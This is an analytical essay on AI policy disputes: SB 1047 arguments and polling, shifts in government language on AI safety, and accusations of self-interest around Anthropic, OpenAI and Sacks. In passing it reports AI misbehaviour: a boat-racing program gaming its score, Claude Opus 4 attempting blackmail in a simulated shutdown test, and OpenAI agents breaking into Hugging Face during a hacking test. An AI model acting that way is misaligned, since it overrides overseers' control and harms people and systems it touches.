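Other opponents attacked the bill's origins, as in Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. People who fear extinction did help to create the bill, including Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who helped draft it. In Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, Alexander, who sympathised with the supporters, described the bill's purpose as reducing the risk of "AI-caused existential catastrophes".

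But the bill's definition of critical harm doesn't mention extinction. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could still want companies to check whether their models would help terrorists. The supporters were also more varied than the label suggests. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) lists the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, parents' groups and technology companies among more than 100 endorsers. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) calls the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation".

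The bill is also a poor example of regulatory capture. Fortune (2024) recalled that many people had been suspicious when Altman asked Congress to regulate AI in May 2023. Yet OpenAI and Google both opposed SB 1047, which would be odd if its purpose was to protect the largest developers from competition. Anthropic lobbied to weaken the bill, and after the August amendments wrote that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, endorsed it.

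Supporters in turn questioned their opponents' financial motives. The American Prospect noted that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator claimed to defend "little tech" but had both invested in OpenAI. It also calculated that three Silicon Valley members of Congress who urged Newsom to veto the bill had received $4.2 million over their careers from technology companies, investors and their employees. Andreessen Horowitz had plenty to gain from defeating the bill, but it was right about the fine-tuning clause. The firm's campaign website also predicted that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. That prediction is harder to check because it depends on what companies would have done under the law.

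### What supporters exaggerated

Besides its mistake about fine-tuning, Wiener's July letter misstated when the Attorney General could sue. It told the firms that this could happen "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". Until August, the bill would have let the Attorney General sue over negligent safety practices before anyone was hurt. Other supporters of the bill knew this and wanted to keep that power. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which uses opinion polls to promote regulation, complained in early August that Anthropic wanted to remove "pre-harm liability". The legislature removed it at Anthropic's request, but even the final bill allowed fines for damage well short of a catastrophe.

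Wiener also wrote that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, so companies would gain nothing by leaving. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the bill contained no such condition and that companies could escape it by moving out of the state. The final definition of "developer" doesn't mention California. Wiener may have intended the bill to apply as he described, but he presented his reading as though the text were clear.

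### Four polls about one bill

Both sides claimed public support. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), which the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm commissioned, found large majorities for the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), which found more opposition than support. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gave respondents arguments from both sides. After critics objected to the wording of such polls, AIPI wrote another with Dean Ball, a researcher at the free-market Mercatus Center who opposed the bill. AIPI reported the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

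| Poll | What the question said for the bill | What it said against the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | Companies must test the most powerful AI and add safeguards if it could help with "shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons" | Nothing | 77% | Not reported |
| AIPI, July | Companies must run safety tests, because future AI may aid cyberattacks and biological weapons | It means needless red tape, drives companies away and hurts small and open-source developers; supporters are "fear mongering" | 59% | 20% |
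| Rosenblatt, August | Nothing | "Small startup companies" could pay tens of millions in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats"; investment and jobs may leave | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with Ball, September | Developers must follow safety protocols, because future AI may aid cyberattacks and biological weapons | It could concentrate power in the industry and harm open-source AI, which helps competition and safety research | 62% | 25% |

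Support ranged from 28% to 77%. The polls differed in their dates and samples as well as their wording, and respondents were not randomly assigned to different wordings, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. But a change in public mood is an unlikely explanation, because AIPI's *Poll* of 4 and 5 August found 65% in favour and Rosenblatt's interviewers began work only four days later.

Both one-sided questions were misleading. Rosenblatt's described fines on small start-ups, although a developer could have faced a first fine of $20 million only if its model had cost $200 million in computing power. Respondents had also just been told that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. Wiener said the poll described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Binder question was closer to the bill's text but left out the new state agency and the perjury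 penalty, both of which were in the bill in May.

Ball's involvement made little difference. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 37 points in the joint poll and by 39 in AIPI's July poll. AIPI's earlier result therefore probably didn't depend on presenting the opposing case weakly, although the joint question ended with the supporters' warning about dangerous uses of AI. Supporters had narrower leads on later questions in the joint poll. When respondents read longer arguments from both sides, 54% agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents. When they read lists of prominent people and organisations on each side, the split was 48% to 33%.

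Wording also changed people's answers about who should regulate AI. When Rosenblatt asked which level of government would handle it best, voters preferred the federal government to the state by 51% to 25%. In the joint poll, the question was what should happen if Congress remained inactive, and 47% wanted California to lead while 34% wanted to leave the matter to the federal government.

Many respondents did not feel strongly about the bill. In AIPI's July poll, 59% supported it, but only 47% wanted their legislators to vote for it, and 38% were unsure. Almost half said a legislator's support for the bill would not affect their own vote. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim by AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, that lawmakers had an "undeniable public mandate". The legislature did not treat the polls as a mandate either. It adopted Anthropic's approach, although 17% preferred that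 approach in AIPI's August poll and 69% wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred.

### The veto

Newsom did not repeat any of the four claims when he rejected the bill. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest models, though smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and so could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it imposed strict standards on large systems even when people used them for basic tasks. According to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom was faulting the bill for doing both too little and too much. The objections are compatible if the law should depend on how people use AI rather than on the size of the model. But a developer can't know every future use of a general-purpose model, which is why the bill's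 drafters wanted tests before release.

Newsom also rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve" and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. His message is therefore weak evidence that the opponents' exaggerations caused the veto. The opponents had hired lobbyists with personal connections to him, and what the lobbyists told him in private is unknown. The exaggerations more plausibly affected the amendments. Brookings thinks that false claims about "guarantees" helped persuade the legislature to replace "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", which is probably a less demanding standard.

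### What followed

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts that included Li. In September 2025 he signed a narrower bill by Senator Scott Wiener, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Wiener's office presented it as turning companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. Part of this approach had appealed to critics of SB 1047, and Ball told Lawfare after the veto that transparency about safety plans was "just a good idea". The next dispute in California was about chatbots. By December 2025 the campaign group Common Sense Media and OpenAI had each proposed a ballot initiative on them, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The argument that Washington should set the rules had clearly returned by then, because federal politicians were discussing whether to override state AI laws. It is less clear whether opponents revived the claims about jail,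 start-ups and open models against SB 53 or in 2026, since nobody seems to have checked the later campaigns as closely as Brookings checked the one against SB 1047.

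## How governments changed their words, from Bletchley Park to the White House

Governments' language about AI has changed more than their actions. In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, signed a warning that AI could do catastrophic harm. Less than three years later, the US president called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax".

### The Bletchley Declaration

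Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Countries including the United States and China signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which warns of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It names two possible causes, deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". "Alignment" is the risk advocates' own term for giving AI goals that match what people want.

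The Bletchley Declaration does not mention extinction, though some of its signatories had done so before. Two months earlier, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had repeated the Statement on AI Risk's warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil 2026). The declaration's concerns include bias, privacy and disinformation. It opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and recommends "pro-innovation" regulation.

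The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration resolved to share research and encouraged companies to be open about their safety plans, but they set no limit on what anyone could build. Britain took the more concrete step of launching an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, which ministers described to Parliament as the world's first, and the United States set up its own.

### Vance in Paris

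In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he added that the future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He made four promises, none of which concerned human control of AI: American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", regulation would be light, AI would be free of ideological bias, and it would create jobs.

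Vance's main argument against safety rules resembled Andreessen's story about bootleggers. He said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for regulation, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. He also promised equal treatment for "big tech, little tech". Andreessen Horowitz had claimed to defend "little tech" in its campaign against SB 1047. Vance's suspicion is reasonable when a company proposes a rule, but it doesn't address the worry about control in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments had signed. Several of his examples of overreach, such as the EU's rules on misinformation, concerned online speech and privacy and had little to do with catastrophe.

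*Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes Vance's caveat that not all concerns about safety "go out the window". He also promised to protect American AI from "theft and misuse".

Supporters exaggerated the contrast with Bletchley. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* described the tone and recommendations of earlier summits as "pessimistic and foreboding". That description fits the Bletchley declaration poorly, since its signatories praised AI's benefits first and didn't ask anyone to slow down.

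According to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025), 61 countries and blocs signed the summit's closing statement, but the United States and Britain did not. A British spokesman quoted by Newsday (2025) said, "This is not about the U.S.," and objected that the text dealt too little with national security, which was a different complaint from Vance's.

### Two institutes change their names

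Three days after Vance's speech, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", which he left to other programmes in his department. He also gave it a new team on criminal misuse.

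For existential risk, the change was mostly in name, since Kyle kept the concern that matters most to risk advocates. He cited a report led by Bengio and wrote that dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted its focus had been on security "from the start".

The present-harms critics had more reason to complain. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported both Kyle's assurance that the institute's work "won't change" and his department's announcement that the institute would drop its focus on bias. Both statements can be true only if the institute had done little about bias before. The episode partly fits the critics' claim that catastrophic risks crowd out present harms, since the government dropped bias and kept catastrophic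 risks. But ministers justified the choice on grounds of national security and crime, not extinction, and fraud and child abuse are present harms too.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025 and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new body "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its headline. MeriTalk quoted Lutnick's complaint that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security". It isn't clear which regulations he meant, because the institute was part of NIST, a standards agency, and tested models by agreement with their developers.

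Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick can't have meant only harms that had already happened, because testers can check whether a model could help cause an AI-designed pandemic before one occurs. Although someone could use the word "demonstrable" to exclude superintelligence, since nobody can demonstrate a permanent loss of control without suffering it, testers can likewise look for early signs that a model resists control.

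Carvao (2025) argued that the renaming marked a real shift from reducing long-term risks to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". Lutnick's language supports this view more than the centre's later work does. In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) explains that developers may hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This lets the government see what a model can do without them. The centre had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. An agreement to test doesn't reveal which dangers the testers look for, so Carvao could still be right that loss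 of control gets less attention than before.

### A hoax and an accord

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone. The same month, President Trump called fears of AI taking over a "hoax". He also said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026).

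Calling the fear a "hoax" accuses the people who voice it of knowing it is false. To support that accusation, Trump would need evidence of what they believe, because evidence that AI is safe would show only that they are mistaken. In his second remark, he concedes that something about AI may need restraining, though he could have had crime or foreign enemies in mind. A guardrail that consists of one person's judgement also lasts only until that person leaves office.

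On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. SB 1047, by contrast, would have made outside audits compulsory.

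Days earlier, Trump's administration had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Risk advocates use "superintelligence" to name what they fear, but many accelerationists also expect it and look forward to it, so using the word in the titles isn't necessarily a concession. The accord changed policy slightly by adding promises that the public can hold companies to, but it doesn't show that Trump had changed his mind about the danger.

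### Three manifestos and their influence

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev try to connect language like this to the camps in the AI debate. They borrow the idea of a "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared vision of a desirable future that science and technology are supposed to bring about. They chose one text for each camp and compared the three on four dimensions. The texts are a 2025 problem statement from MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute; Andreessen's manifesto; and the research philosophy of Gebru's institute, DAIR.

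| Dimension | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Extinction, unless governments halt or strictly control AI | Growing abundance | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
| Social order and values | Survival comes first, and everyone loses if AI escapes control | Entrepreneurs drive progress and regulators obstruct it | Communities share power and receive pay for taking part in research |
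| Role of science and technology | Dangerous once AI does the research | The source of growth and moral progress | Always political, and sometimes best left unbuilt |
| Determinism or human agency | Catastrophe without a global "off switch" | Prosperity only through free markets | Deeper inequality without grass-roots resistance |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt the writer's remedy. They argue that this narrows the choices governments consider. "Deterministic" seems the wrong word for a conditional warning, since a doctor who says a patient will die without an operation isn't saying that death is inevitable. Their better point is that each text offers only one kind of remedy.

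They also claim that such visions are "increasingly materializing in state policy". Biden's 2023 executive order, for example, used a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, which they say reflects a belief that bigger models are more dangerous. Trump's January 2025 order on AI leadership reflects the accelerationists' belief that regulation holds progress back. These are resemblances, which could arise because officials read the manifestos, or because officials and manifesto writers drew on the same experts or reacted to the same events. MIRI's text appeared two years after Biden's order, so any influence on it must have come from earlier writings that the study doesn't trace.

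The British example shows how loose the matching can be. Oldenburg and Papyshev credit the AI Security Institute with covering bias, in line with the present-harms critics, although Kyle had told Parliament that it would not focus on bias. They acknowledge a larger gap, that it is "unclear how exactly these ideas enter the policymakers' imaginaries", and leave the mechanism to future research.

Bareis and colleagues make a similar claim about extinction warnings in the introduction to a review of 81 academic papers. They have better evidence for one case, because von der Leyen used the Statement's words, which shows that it reached her but not that it changed European law. Another of their examples doesn't fit. They write that Vance's ties to Andreessen and the investor Peter Thiel helped move the existential-risk agenda "into the center of US policymaking", but Andreessen calls that agenda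 a cult, and Vance went to Paris to turn the discussion away from it.

### Other explanations

A change of government is the simplest explanation for the American turn in 2025. Vance spoke three weeks after Trump took office, and Shivaram (2025) noted that Trump had been criticising Biden's warier approach. It explains less about Britain, where Labour had governed for seven months before the renaming. It can't explain May 2026, when the same American administration was considering "pre-clearance of new models", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It also doesn't explain who had persuaded the new government. Vance's use of "little tech" suggests that investors supplied some of his vocabulary, though not necessarily his opinions.

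Lobbying is hard to separate from rhetoric because lobbyists are among those who bring arguments to officials. Richards (2025), who works for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed Vance's speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift" that matched the Chamber's goals. Shared goals don't show that the Chamber influenced the speech, and an administration that already disliked regulation would have needed little persuading.

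Competition with China appears in nearly all the later statements. Vance warned other countries against an "authoritarian master", Lutnick wanted to study "adversaries' AI systems", and DSIT's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a statement from Kyle's department, called on democracies to keep their lead. But the rivalry already existed when China and the United States signed the same declaration in 2023, so it can explain the change only if it became more urgent. That is plausible, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model three weeks before the Paris summit. Rivalry doesn't always favour speed, though, and it may also have given Washington a reason to open its dialogue with Beijing.

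Actual incidents are a better explanation for the events of 2026 than for those of 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability, and the accord followed two months later. The May testing agreements came before the break-in, though worries about cybersecurity may have contributed to them. Trump's language moved the other way after the incident, so any effect it had on him was more on what he was willing to sign than on his rhetoric.

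### What officials say when asked

The most direct evidence on officials' opinions comes from American local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% between the surveys, with increases from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

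ChatGPT, the pause letter and Yudkowsky's TIME essay all appeared between the surveys, and the Statement on AI Risk around the time of the second. Hatz and colleagues note that many analysts credit ChatGPT with the surge in regulation, but they can't rule out other influences. Officials don't seem to have worried only about extinction, and it may not have been their main worry, since 83% expected more surveillance and 69% more misinformation. Just over half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, which may make them rely more on whoever briefs them.

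Local officials did not write the vice president's Paris speech or rename the national institutes. Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend interviewing the policymakers involved, but nobody seems to have published interviews with the people who did.

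## Accusations of self-interest: Sacks and Anthropic, OpenAI's subpoenas and the "MisAnthropic" statement

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of frightening people to get regulation that would hurt its competitors. The same month, nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI revealed that the company had subpoenaed their private messages because it suspected Elon Musk was behind the groups. A year later the Center for AI Safety promoted a statement accusing Anthropic of trading on a reputation for safety it no longer deserved. All three disputes were about motives, but much of what the accusers claimed can be checked against lobbying records, funding records and published policies.

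### Clark's essay and Sacks's reply

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote an essay about his fear of the technology his company builds. He argued that AI is "more akin to something grown than something made", a line quoted in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025). Engineers set up the training, but they don't design or fully understand the result. Clark's example was a boat-racing program from his years at OpenAI, which learned to go in circles hitting the same targets because that scored more points than finishing the race. He worried that far more capable systems would pursue the wrong goal just as persistently, and noted that AI was already helping to build its successors.

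Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and said he was "deeply afraid". Blaze Media's *The laws freaked-out AI founders want won't save us from tech slavery* (2025), a hostile column, mocked the essay but praised his wish to hear more from labour groups and religious leaders. The word "creature" made him easy to mock, and he could have made his argument without it, because the boat program wasn't a creature and still did something its designers hadn't intended.

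Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. He had made a more careful case in May 2025, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account on a partisan site. He said then that mass job losses and a superintelligence beyond human control were "legitimate things to worry about", but that Anthropic hyped them beyond the evidence and must have an agenda. His October post kept the accusation of an agenda but dropped the complaint about evidence, which Clark could have answered by providing some.

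Amodei responded in a public statement a week later. He pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had endorsed, exempts developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its heaviest requirements. He also said that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's customers. The company would prefer a single federal standard, he added. The revenue threshold directly addresses Sacks's claim about start-ups. The point about customers is weaker, because a company can welcome start-ups that pay to use its models and still want fewer start-ups training competing ones.

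Albergotti, a technology editor, thought Sacks's accusation was convenient for accelerationists in the White House and some of Anthropic's competitors. After years of weighing corporate claims, he judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". The blogger Mowshowitz gives a reason to agree in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. AI companies, especially Anthropic, discourage their employees from talking about extinction, which would be odd if they were using fear as marketing. But a company that wants particular rules might prefer that only its executives speak, since an employee who calls for a halt to all development threatens the business. Sincerity doesn't rule out regulatory capture either. The Baptists in the story of the Baptists and bootleggers were sincere, and a sincere company can still draft rules that suit it.

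### OpenAI's subpoenas

Musk co-founded OpenAI and later sued to stop it from restructuring as a more conventional business. During the lawsuit, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to groups that had criticised the restructuring. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, wrote on X in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had brought one to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Encode had co-sponsored SB 1047 and had just campaigned for SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, described a similar visit. NBC News reported that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas.

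OpenAI asked Encode about its funders and its contacts with Musk. According to Calvin, it also demanded his private messages about SB 53, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees. Johnston said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists, congressional offices, former employees and members of the public his group had talked to about the restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk and had not fully disclosed who paid for its work. OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it, and he called subpoenas to outsiders who join a lawsuit routine. Calvin answered that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. He believed OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate supporters of a bill while legislators were still debating it. Johnston said he would happily have answered a simple question about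 Musk's money.

OpenAI's questions about funding were reasonable, because payments from Musk or messages coordinating with him would have confirmed its suspicion. The demand for messages about SB 53 is much harder to justify, because Musk's lawsuit was about OpenAI's structure, not California's safety rules. Kwon's explanation also fits Encode better than the Midas Project, which had not filed a brief for Musk. Proof that Musk had fully funded the groups would still not have answered their objections to the restructuring.

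Calvin said that Encode refused to hand over his private messages and that OpenAI never replied to its objection. No court seems to have ruled on the wider demands, and OpenAI does not seem to have published any evidence that Musk funded either group. OpenAI's failure to reply fits Calvin's view that it meant to intimidate, though lawyers also drop requests that aren't worth a fight. Either way, small nonprofits had to deal with lawyers in the middle of a campaign. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly criticised the subpoenas and said he might be risking his career by doing so.

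### The charges in the "MisAnthropic" statement

Johnston later signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* against Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. The statement appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The share sale raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint. The signatories wrote that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and urged people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power".

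The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports at least 80 signatories to the statement. They include Nate Soares, who wants superintelligence banned, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism as Beff Jezos. Another is Émile Torres, who coined "TESCREAL" with Gebru to criticise both men's movements. The statement contains no specific request to investors, which probably made it easier to get these people to sign, since they would not have agreed on one.

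The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, according to Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026), and the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to the centre. In its own announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the centre understated this role by writing that it had "joined" the coalition.

The first charge is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, "yet races to build it first". The evidence for this is good because much of it comes from Anthropic. In its filing with the US financial regulator, the company described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, which it presented as a possible competitive advantage. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told reporters that Anthropic boasts of this "in private", but the filing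 is public.

Amodei disputes the word "races". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), he said on the day of the share sale that AI's help had made it possible to drive at 200 miles an hour instead of 60, and that Anthropic might choose 90. That would still be a 50% increase in speed. The same article cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI, which would be closer to 120 miles an hour in Amodei's comparison.

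The second charge is that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". According to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), Anthropic promised in 2023 not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections, even if its competitors carried on. It dropped that promise in February 2026. It now says it will consider a delay if it is ahead of its competitors and judges that continuing would materially increase the risk of catastrophe. It also promised to publish risk reports every three to six months and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

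Anthropic did weaken the pledge, but it did so openly. It published the new policy, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan discussed it with *Time*, denying that it was a U-turn. Anthropic's reason was that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. That is a serious argument, but a promise to pause whatever competitors do is only worth something if the company keeps it when it has competitors. The same argument was available in 2023, when Anthropic had competitors and made the promise anyway.

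The third charge is that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The Center for AI Safety says that Anthropic resisted SB 1047, the AEGIS Act and New York's RAISE Act, and privately wanted federal rules to override state ones. Exame considers the record more complicated, since Anthropic gave SB 1047 qualified support after it was amended and endorsed SB 53. The centre's explanation is that Anthropic backs rules it already meets and resists rules that would limit its plans.

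A leaked draft of a federal bill supports the centre on this point. Politico published the draft in October 2026, after Anthropic had been showing it to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, and the bill would override some state laws. Hashim argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the bill might make dangerous models harder to stop than they already were.

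Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine. Anthony Cimino, who leads its dealings with the federal government, said that congressional offices had asked what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulates the bill it is asking for, so the draft shows what compromise it would accept. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the text.

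Anthropic did not immediately answer The National's questions about the statement. The next day Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, though he did not present this as a reply. On 30 November he proposed laws that would go further than the leaked draft. Evaluators would work inside AI companies, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) also quotes his announcement that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. He still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

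Some signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and Mary Rasenberger runs the Authors Guild, which has been fighting AI companies over the use of books in training. Hendrycks told Gizmodo that other organisations agreed in private but feared for their funding or relationships if they signed. He didn't name them, so nobody can check his claim. The researcher Nathan Lambert, another critic of Anthropic, declined to support the statement because he found it too strong.

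### Which rules would favour Anthropic

To show regulatory capture, Sacks would need evidence that Anthropic sought rules because they would protect it from competitors. Outsiders can't observe the company's reasons, but they can find out whom a rule would hurt, whether Anthropic asked for it, and what the company has voluntarily given up.

In August 2026, Sacks criticised the industry body that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wanted to test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted years of delay and "pure regulatory capture". Sacks had left the White House by then, though Texas Public Radio still considered him influential there. A rich company can survive a long delay more easily than a start-up can. But if only the largest developers have to submit their models, as with the heaviest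 duties in SB 53, the delays will mostly affect Anthropic and its biggest rivals. Whether Sacks is right therefore depends on how large a developer must be before the law applies to it.

Anthropic has a clearer interest in limits on open models, because it has never released an open model. In July 2026 Nvidia organised a letter against such limits. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, doubts Anthropic's assurance that it opposes a ban. Limits would hurt its competitors and hardly affect Anthropic itself. But someone sincerely worried about AI risk would also want limits, because developers can't switch off downloaded copies. Anthropic's position on open models is therefore poor evidence of its motives.

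Better evidence comes from cases where safety and profit conflict, such as the leaked draft. Anthropic's draft set a high bar for blocking a model, which is what a company with models to sell would want, while someone who feared catastrophe would want a low one. This suggests self-interest, but not the kind Sacks described. He accused Anthropic of seeking heavy rules to crush small competitors, whereas the draft would have protected every large developer from heavy rules.

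Other evidence favours Anthropic. It refused to drop restrictions on the military's use of its models, and in November 2026 it was still in a legal battle with the White House over those restrictions. According to From the New World's *E/acc Cancel Culture?*, when Anthropic gave SB 1047 qualified support, Garry Tan of Y Combinator warned that the company's customers were watching how "decelerationist" its policy staff were. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagreed with its largest rivals over a Massachusetts proposal to make big developers hire independent evaluators. The six-week delay may also have been expensive, but outsiders can't tell how long the work would otherwise have taken.

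*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the company sometimes takes bold stands despite substantial harm to itself and at other times disappoints badly. This conclusion fits the record better than Sacks's claim that Anthropic is following a single strategy. Amodei's proposed waiting period would be a good test, because it would set back the leading company most. If Anthropic keeps lobbying for it while in the lead, the charge of regulatory capture will be harder to believe.

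### Exaggerating danger and ignoring it

Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, accuses Anthropic of relying on "sci-fi warnings" and of hypocrisy for building the systems it warns about. He cites a simulated shutdown test in which the model Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs. But if that result is alarming, the warnings are less like science fiction. Sacks has the same difficulty, because he accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering but also worries that it will train a superintelligence to feel free to reject human instructions. He calls this a "recipe for Frankenstein", and it is close to what Clark feared.

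Whether Anthropic can be both exaggerating danger and "ignoring danger" depends on what the second accusation means. If it means that Anthropic doesn't act on its own warnings, the two fit together well, because a company that doesn't believe its warnings won't take the precautions they imply. If it means that Anthropic is putting people at risk, both accusations can be true only if the danger is smaller than the company claims but still too large for its precautions. For example, both would be true of a company that put the chance of catastrophe at 25% when the real chance was 5% and its precautions were adequate only for a chance of 0.1%. If the real chance is zero, the company may be a hypocrite, but it isn't endangering anyone through loss of control.

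This helps explain how Soares and Verdon could sign the same text. Both can see a gap between Anthropic's words and its conduct without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. They may also mean different things by "reckless". Soares expects everyone to die if anyone builds superintelligence, while an accelerationist can object to one company's power without fearing extinction.

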